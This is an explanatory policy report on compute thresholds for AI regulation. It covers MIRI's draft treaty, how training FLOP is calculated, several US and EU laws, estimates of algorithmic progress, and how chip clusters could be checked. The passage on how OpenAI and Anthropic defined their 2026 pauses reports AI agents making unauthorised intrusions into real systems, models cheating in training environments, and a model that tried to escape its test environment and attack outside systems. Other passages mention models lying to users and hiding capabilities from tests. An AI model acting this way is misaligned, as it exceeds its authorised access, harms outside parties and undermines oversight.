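MIRI answers that the training limit is deliberately far below today's largest runs. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, and better methods keep making models of a given size more capable. With a ban at 10^24 FLOP, 64 H100s would be too many, because they could reach that limit in six months. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the training limit. If negotiators raised it to 10^25 FLOP, a limit of 160 H100s would give the same two-year delay.

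A stronger objection is that a government could end up spending much of its enforcement effort on owners who hold very little of the world's computing power. MIRI considers clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find and those below 100 potentially quite difficult. Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres, so a limit of 100 H100-equivalents would still cover the great majority of chips and spare many small owners.

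MIRI replies that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. It calculates that 100 H100s could complete a banned training run in four months. That is a good reason for officials to know about such clusters, but a weaker reason to move all of them. Owners with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents could keep their chips on site if they registered them and accepted occasional inspections. But inspectors would then have many more places to visit, which the draft is meant to avoid.

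The limit could also become too high over time. MIRI cites research finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To give the same protection, a cluster limit would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. Within five years, it would be low enough to cover most consumer PC hardware.

Under the draft, the head of its technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days both the United States and China would have to agree to the change. MIRI already suggests that a limit of eight H100-equivalents might be necessary. It doesn't want governments to monitor home computers, so the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

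## Limits on the size of a training run

A limit on training runs restricts what people do with chips rather than how many they own. In MIRI's draft agreement, the chip limit exists largely to make the training limit enforceable. Regulators applying a training limit have to estimate how much computation went into a model and decide which computation counts.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

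Developers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it processes in training, and then by six. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

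- 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 chips. At 40% utilisation:

- (30.84 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is 16% higher. Some of the gap may come from failures and restarts, which use chip time without contributing to the finished model. Both results fall between 10^25 and 10^26, so the difference wouldn't change how any current law treats Llama, but it could determine whether a model close to a limit falls above or below it.

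Developers can use the first method before a run starts, because they choose the size of the model and the amount of data. A cloud company that rents out the chips may know neither, so it would have to use the second method and estimate the utilisation.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the first method should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times the correct total and above the threshold.

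A law must also specify how to count operations on numbers of different lengths. MIRI would count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer therefore couldn't halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

### What counts towards the total

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both count fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute. MIRI's draft instead sets a separate, lower limit for each post-training run and doesn't add successive runs together. A developer could ask to train an existing model ten times, using just under 10^23 FLOP each time, and add almost 10^24 FLOP in total. Inspectors could refuse, because they would have to approve every run of that size, but a cumulative limit would be clearer.

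If a limit counts each continuous process separately, a developer can also evade it during pre-training by saving a half-trained model and resuming the next day. A better rule would count all the computation that produced the model's current parameters.

The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count, because the model generates many answers and learns from only some of them. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token generates 500 billion tokens and trains on 100 billion of them. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^23 FLOP, and training takes another 6 × 10^22. The run is below MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP if only the training counts, but above it, at 1.6 × 10^23, if generation counts too. MIRI defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which probably includes the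 generation.

The same question arises when one model writes the training data for another. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, and *Keep the Future Human* counts the training of both towards the small model's total. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP training a small model on one trillion tokens written by Llama 3 405B. Under this rule, the small model's total is 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act mentions the generation of synthetic data but not the training of the larger model. If the total includes only the small model's training and the generation of its data, it is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

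The strict rule makes sense because a small model can acquire some of a larger one's abilities with little compute. But the rule could put a model small enough to run on a phone above a limit meant for frontier systems. Developers also may not know which of the texts they collected from the internet were written by an AI, or by which one.

Abandoned runs matter more for a ban than for a duty on released models, because a developer that passes a prohibited total has broken the ban even if it then deletes the model. A limit on each run still leaves much research unrestricted, since final runs account for only a minority of developers' R&D compute spending. MIRI partly addresses this by treating a large "hyperparameter search", in which a developer trains many versions of a model to compare settings, as a single training run. Fifty versions at 3 × 10^22 FLOP each would total 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP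 and break the ban, although each alone would only need approval.

Splitting a run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a limit on the model's total covers distributed training without any special wording. Splitting the work between companies is harder to regulate. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, one company might train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and sell it to another, which trains it with 8 × 10^24 more. The finished model has used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither company has exceeded the limit. A law can prevent this by counting all the training a model has received, whichever company did it, and requiring sellers to disclose the total.

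The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The buyer in this example would meet that test, because it doubled the total training compute.

Companies could also train several models separately and merge their parameters. MIRI doesn't mention merging in its definitions, but its draft would permit only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so officials could decline to approve merging.

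### Proposals that forbid large runs

The limits on training compute in international proposals for a ban differ by a factor of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals and finds that only four specify a limit. The other four focus on verification.

MIRI's limits are the lowest of the four. Anyone could carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. For larger runs, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical body its training code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour looked worrying.

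New runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exception. MIRI's examples include safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The United States or China could veto any exception.

For a model that already existed when the agreement began, all further training would count as post-training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. MIRI thinks governments can prevent large modifications even to models they can no longer recall. The limit would let a developer train Llama 3 405B on another 41 billion tokens, or DeepSeek-V3 on another 450 billion. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is higher because it uses far fewer parameters for each token.

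MIRI's chip limit is much less effective at preventing these modifications than at preventing new large models. An unsupervised owner of 16 H100s would need two years for a banned new run but could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. The memory limit makes the largest models harder to modify, but some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small share of the parameters and need far less memory.

The idea of a worldwide cap predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a critical threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* lists as 10^25 FLOP. Governments could restrict access to the hardware through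 licences and export controls, or require hardware that works in large clusters only with authorisation.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP. The US government would ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed it if they are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. Including companies that use US-made chips may add little, because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Companies operating in the United States would also have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. A proposal listed under the name Miotti in *How to Catch a GPU* has the same two thresholds.

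A limit of 10^27 would still restrict the largest developers, since Anthropic's site at New Carlisle could reach it in about two months.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Six months after introducing his construction bill, Sanders joined Representative Greg Casar of Texas in proposing direct limits on AI development. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI.

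The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release in the Orlando Advocate, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it more broadly, as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so.

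The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get federal approval before releasing it. Each company would also have to hold a charter from the federal government, and regulators would have unrestricted access to its premises, employees and AI systems.

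According to secondary reports, the pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a threshold that is adjusted each year, and covers modification and fine-tuning as well as new training. The sponsors' summary and press release give no compute figure. If the reports are right, the fine-tuning clause could affect many more people than the limit on new runs.

For example, a hospital might fine-tune Llama 3 405B on 10 million tokens of medical notes. MIRI's draft measures the new computation, about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is small enough to be allowed without supervision. Under the reported clause, the hospital would be modifying a covered system, because the clause measures the original model and training Llama 3 405B took more than 10^25 FLOP.

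A strict ban on modification could also stop a developer from retraining an old model to refuse dangerous requests. Congress could make an exception for safety repairs, but officials would need a way to check that developers weren't using the exception to add other abilities.

Casar told reporters that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", which suggests that he wants existing services to continue. The ban on precursor characteristics may conflict with that assurance. MIRI notes that current models already tend to lie to users despite their developers' efforts, so a court that read "deceive humans" literally could apply the ban to models already in use.

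Unlike the construction bill, this one sets penalties. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction.

Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Roll Call reports another objection, that the United States shouldn't impose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but the domestic pause would take effect without it. Like the construction bill, this bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

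### Laws that attach duties to large runs

Laws already in force impose extra duties on some developers based on training compute, but none of them limits how large a model can be.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model doesn't present such risks despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if that model does present them.

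California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers that meet these requirements can train models of any size.

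President Biden's executive order, since revoked, also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Applying the 10^26 threshold to all AI would have missed many specialised biological models, which usually need much less compute than a large language model.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to a ban. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up a testing programme for advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part and hand over whatever officials requested, including the code, training data and model parameters, and nobody could deploy a covered system without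 complying.

The developer could still train the model before anyone tested it, so the bill is a poor way to prevent dangers that arise during training or internal use. It is a reasonable way to examine models before their public release. The fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day. At that minimum rate, a year's fines would total $365 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026.

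### The 2023 call for a pause

The best-known call for a training pause, the open letter of March 2023, set the threshold at "more powerful than GPT-4" and gave no compute figure. According to the passage quoted in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the letter called for a public, verifiable pause by all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers didn't agree quickly.

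The letter's wording described what its signatories worried about, and the public could understand it without knowing what a FLOP is. But an inspector couldn't easily apply it, because a model can be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at translation, and the letter didn't specify which tests to use. A developer might also not learn that it had broken the pause until it had finished the model.

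Converting the letter's limit into FLOP changes which models it covers. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a fifth of that and outscored the original GPT-4 on common benchmarks, so it would fall under the letter's wording but not under a limit equal to GPT-4's training compute.

AI companies have made similar promises. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if its technology outgrew its ability to operate safely, unless safeguards were in place. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself when it had reached that point.

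### Models already above the lines

Public counts of large models are incomplete because several leading developers don't disclose their training compute. In mid-2025, MIRI estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June of that year. Both numbers have very likely risen since.

| Training compute | Main rules at this line | Existing models above it |
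|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI: approval and monitoring | Very many; a model with 7 billion parameters passes it after 240 billion tokens |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI: ban on new runs | 50 to 100 in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: duties; Al Ramiah and colleagues: ban; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause, according to secondary reports | More than 30 in June 2025, including Llama 3 405B |
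| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53: duties; S. 2938: testing before release | Fewer, with no reliable public count |
| 10^27 FLOP | *Keep the Future Human*: ban | Probably none, if the largest runs used about 5 × 10^26 |

Anyone can download the models just above MIRI's threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI estimates that training them took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively.

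A training pause leaves the abilities of existing models in place, along with any harm they cause. Companies could also improve their services without changing a model's parameters, for example by writing better prompts or giving the model more computing time for each answer. MIRI's definition of training doesn't include these methods.

Duties can apply to finished models more easily than a limit on training size can, because a company can still write a risk assessment or improve its security after training. The EU's AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

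MIRI's draft agreement doesn't settle how its limits apply to models that are still being trained when it takes effect. Suppose a developer has already spent 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a run by then. If the unfinished model counts as an AI "created before this Agreement", the developer could add up to 10^23 FLOP with the inspectors' approval. If it doesn't, the run has already passed the 10^24 limit and would have to stop at once. Developers who knew the starting date in advance would have a strong reason to finish their largest runs before it.

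## Whether training compute still predicts capability

Any FLOP limit on training is based on the assumption that models below it are less dangerous than models above it. A duty to test or report can work if this is roughly true, because regulators can correct mistakes later. But a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe would fail if even one model below the limit were catastrophically dangerous.

Compute predicts capability well as long as developers keep their methods and data quality the same. A language model's errors in predicting text then fall smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Developers use this pattern, called a scaling law, to forecast a large run's results from small ones. But both methods and data quality keep improving. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that prediction error is hard to translate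 into what a model can do in the real world.

MIRI still prefers a limit on FLOP to a limit on capability. Developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain.

### How quickly the required compute falls

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Most estimates also include the effect of better training data. The estimates range widely, partly because they measure different things.

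Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each year's better methods have the same effect as adding parameters and data:

- prediction error ≈ A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

The effective amounts are the real ones multiplied by a factor that grows every year, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. On this model, the compute needed for a given error halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), so it falls to about a third each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates, which are similar, including a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the compute needed falls about fourfold a year. However, the 2024 study covers only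 pre-training, and its data end before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve reasoning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about 6 times a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on compute and on the quality of the methods:

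- capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimates of k come from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation shared the same methods and data. These estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

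That result depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The estimate is 20 times a year using only the Llama 3.1 generation, and the full range is 1 to 50. The same data suggest that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed constant, compared with 0.55 units a year at the frontier. A cap on training compute alone might therefore only halve the speed of progress.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates of the three. Its author measured catch-up progress, or how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found each model that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through these models over time. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of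 16 a year. The factor is about 60 in an average that gives more weight to the better-documented scores. Overall, the author expects a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

A comparison of two Chinese models supports a high estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. But the method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is fragile, because the estimated yearly fall ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold depending on the score chosen. A critic in the comments argued that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3 405B and Grok 3, produced the result. The author removed both and still found a 16- to 44-fold yearly fall, and the critic withdrew that point. Recent models may also score well partly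 because developers train them with these benchmarks in mind. Even so, the author and the critic made similar forecasts for the following year, with the author expecting a 20-fold fall at one score and the critic a 13-fold fall.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

The training compute needed for a capability falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in 12 months × log(10) ÷ log(annual factor), where the annual factor is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to fall to 10^22 FLOP, below which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring.

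| Estimate | Annual fall in required compute | From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 12 months | 3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

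The faster rates are right for a capability that already exists, such as helping a novice make a weapon, but less suitable for one that nobody has reached. Catch-up is fast partly because developers can copy the leaders' methods and train on outputs from the leaders' models, which they couldn't do with a superintelligence that a moratorium had prevented.

A moratorium might also slow algorithmic progress itself, because some improvements seem to save more compute in larger runs. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a model released nearly six years earlier, although their designs aren't very different. Better data probably explains much of the gain, and the effect of run size is another explanation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind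 today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes 72% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to that change of design.

If much of the measured progress came from applying a few old ideas in ever larger runs, a cap on run size would slow some of that kind of progress. The evidence that it did is thin, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and their results are extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI notes that models recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs.

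### Reinforcement learning and longer inference

Pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers have since found that reinforcement learning can add far more capability per FLOP. OpenAI used it to make o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute, and that using the same amount for further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

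Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance without taking it over a legal compute limit. It raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1-Zero started from, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning took about 6.6 × 10^23 and the total was about 4 × 10^24. Both models are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the threshold treats them alike. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 for post-training would have prevented the improvement, which is a good reason to have a separate limit.

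A law could count each FLOP of reinforcement learning more heavily than a FLOP of pre-training. But nobody knows what the right weight is, and it probably depends on how good the model already is. It also depends on the reward model, a separate AI that scores the outputs during reinforcement learning. Developers can use a lot of compute on a reward model without adding to the official total for the model it helps train.

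Some of o1's improvement came from using more computation on each answer during inference. Users can also make a finished model more capable by connecting it to tools. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programmer by giving it access to external tools and databases. Neither change adds training compute, so only a limit on inference, such as the cap in FLOP/s that Aguirre proposes, would restrict them.

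### Distillation

Distillation can give a small "student" model most of a larger "teacher" model's abilities with very little compute. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. At the same ratio, a student of Llama 3 405B would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just above MIRI's limit. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not apply to modern models, but leading developers now commonly use distillation.

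Distillation complicates a moratorium because the teacher models already exist. A treaty that banned new runs above 10^24 FLOP would still let people use older, larger models, and anyone with a copy of their parameters could train student models below the limit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

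Distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, so it is a serious problem for a limit meant to stop criminals from getting a known capability, but a smaller one for a limit meant to prevent superintelligence.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 despite its smaller final training run. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was slightly larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, even though training compute fell. A compute limit set between the GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 training runs would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted GPT-5.

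Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to reinforcement learning for reasoning. In its rough, hypothetical illustration, OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could match that performance after only $20 million of pre-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

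Epoch AI treats GPT-5 as an exception, and expected in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Once developers have learned to apply a new method in large runs, more compute should again produce a better model. This supports using training compute to identify which developers to watch, but gives less support to a fixed limit on compute, because the next new method could again produce a more capable model with less.

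### How OpenAI and Anthropic defined their pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026, and neither used a FLOP limit to decide what to stop. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

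OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The size of a run mattered to these decisions, but OpenAI published no compute figure in FLOP.

Some of OpenAI's new rules depend on capability. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a more powerful model, it monitors every use that involves tools. It added that rule on 7 August because Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing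 cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of that training has resumed, but some environments will stay closed until staff have reviewed them.

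In April, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of these environments, including tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. In a later experiment, it deliberately trained a model in environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. The kind of training therefore affected how dangerous the model was, independently of the number of FLOP.

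These definitions suit the danger the companies faced, which came from models that could act on other computers while still in training or testing. A model in pre-training only predicts text and has no opportunity to attack a website, however large the run, so a FLOP limit would have stopped pre-training instead of the work that posed this danger.

Pauses on "higher-risk" training environments would be harder to use in a law or treaty than limits on FLOP, because outsiders can verify FLOP more easily than the contents of a training environment. An inspector would have to see what each job on a cluster was doing and agree with the company on which environments are "higher-risk". The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. According to Axios, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment in February that it would pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control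 them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry.

### MIRI's case for 10^24

One response to this uncertainty is to set the limit far below any level that seems dangerous. MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. MIRI doesn't think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it believes they may be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own.

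The low figure also allows for delay, since MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to take effect. If the required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years' time will achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP now. If it falls by a factor of 16, the same run will achieve what now takes 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is not far below the largest runs so far. Much of the apparent margin could therefore disappear before the treaty takes effect.

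MIRI calls its limit "a gamble". It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP would be too little even with methods developed illegally afterwards.

One commenter on MIRI's proposal warned that policymakers may reject it as extreme, because its compute threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. That comparison is weaker than it looks, since those laws allow training above their thresholds, although they impose duties on it. The commenter also thought political feasibility had determined the existing thresholds more than safety analysis had.

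A better objection is that the limit would affect many companies and universities that are nowhere near the frontier, because a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would sacrifice a huge amount of value. Its draft lets people keep using existing models and allows exceptions for uses such as medicine, which reduces that loss but doesn't remove it.

Another commenter argued that a plan should depend on what governments can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for a superintelligence, a single H100 at full speed could train one in about 28 hours, and no inspector could prevent it. MIRI's limit would therefore help only if a superintelligence needs more than 10^24 FLOP, or if inspectors can recognise and stop a dangerous run below that. Nobody can currently show that either condition holds. This uncertainty is still a reason to prefer a low limit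 to no limit, because a lower limit rules out more of the possible routes to superintelligence.

### Revising the limit every year

Legislators could lower a limit as methods improve. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 after one year and 10^23 after two to keep the same capability out of reach. If regulators assumed a factor of 3 when the true figure was 10, their limit would be 37 times too high after three years.

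Frequent revision also makes the law harder to plan around, and each revision extends it to smaller developers. Epoch AI thinks frequent revision would probably be enough if only pre-training methods were improving. But reinforcement learning, distillation and tools also change how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and the change isn't steady enough to capture in a formula.

### Capability tests as a second trigger

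Epoch AI suggests combining compute with tests of what models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly treats a compute threshold as a way to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, such as through reporting and evaluations. A moratorium could require developers above a low FLOP threshold to test their models, and use the results to decide which developers have to stop.

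OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that evidence of a model's capabilities can be used to decide when to slow its development. Early evidence of Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to slow the model's development and release, and further tests confirmed that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's evaluators had to create a new test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws because Astra might have learned the answers to an older test during training.

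Tests can also miss the problem. Anthropic reviewed its own incidents and reported that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Testing a model after training is also too late if the danger begins during training, though regulators could reduce that risk by requiring tests at intervals during each large run. For the catastrophe that worries MIRI, tests would still be a supplement to a compute limit, because a model might become dangerous between tests or conceal its capabilities.

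### Limits on algorithmic research

MIRI's draft would try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. In monitored runs, inspectors would probably approve only methods that existed before the agreement. If this worked, training with 10^24 FLOP would produce roughly the same capability from year to year, and the limit would need fewer revisions. MIRI's claim that compute tracks capability "reasonably well" relies partly on these restrictions.

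Restrictions on algorithmic research would be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. At 40% utilisation, one H100 can perform 10^18 FLOP in about 42 minutes, enough for the largest experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Researchers could therefore look for better methods on hardware far below any monitoring threshold, though they would have to try a method in a larger run to be sure it worked there. People can also share new methods without moving any chips. MIRI expects enforcement to become even harder if AI systems that can do this research are widely available.

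## Checking chip clusters and the work they do

A developer has to apply for permits to build a data centre, but a chip owner who intends to break a limit on chips or training has no reason to tell anyone. Officials would have to find the chips and then learn what they are computing.

Enforcing a limit on clusters depends mainly on finding the chips. If an inspector finds 24 unregistered H100s in one building, the owner has breached MIRI's draft agreement, whatever the chips were doing. Finding them isn't enough to detect distributed training, because an inspector can't see from the racks whether distant chips are working together.

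Enforcing a limit on training requires both finding chip clusters and checking the work they do. A registered cluster can serve a chatbot one day and carry out a banned training run the next, so a list of its chips doesn't show whether the owner is complying. Monitoring that cluster won't reveal training on a second one that nobody has found.

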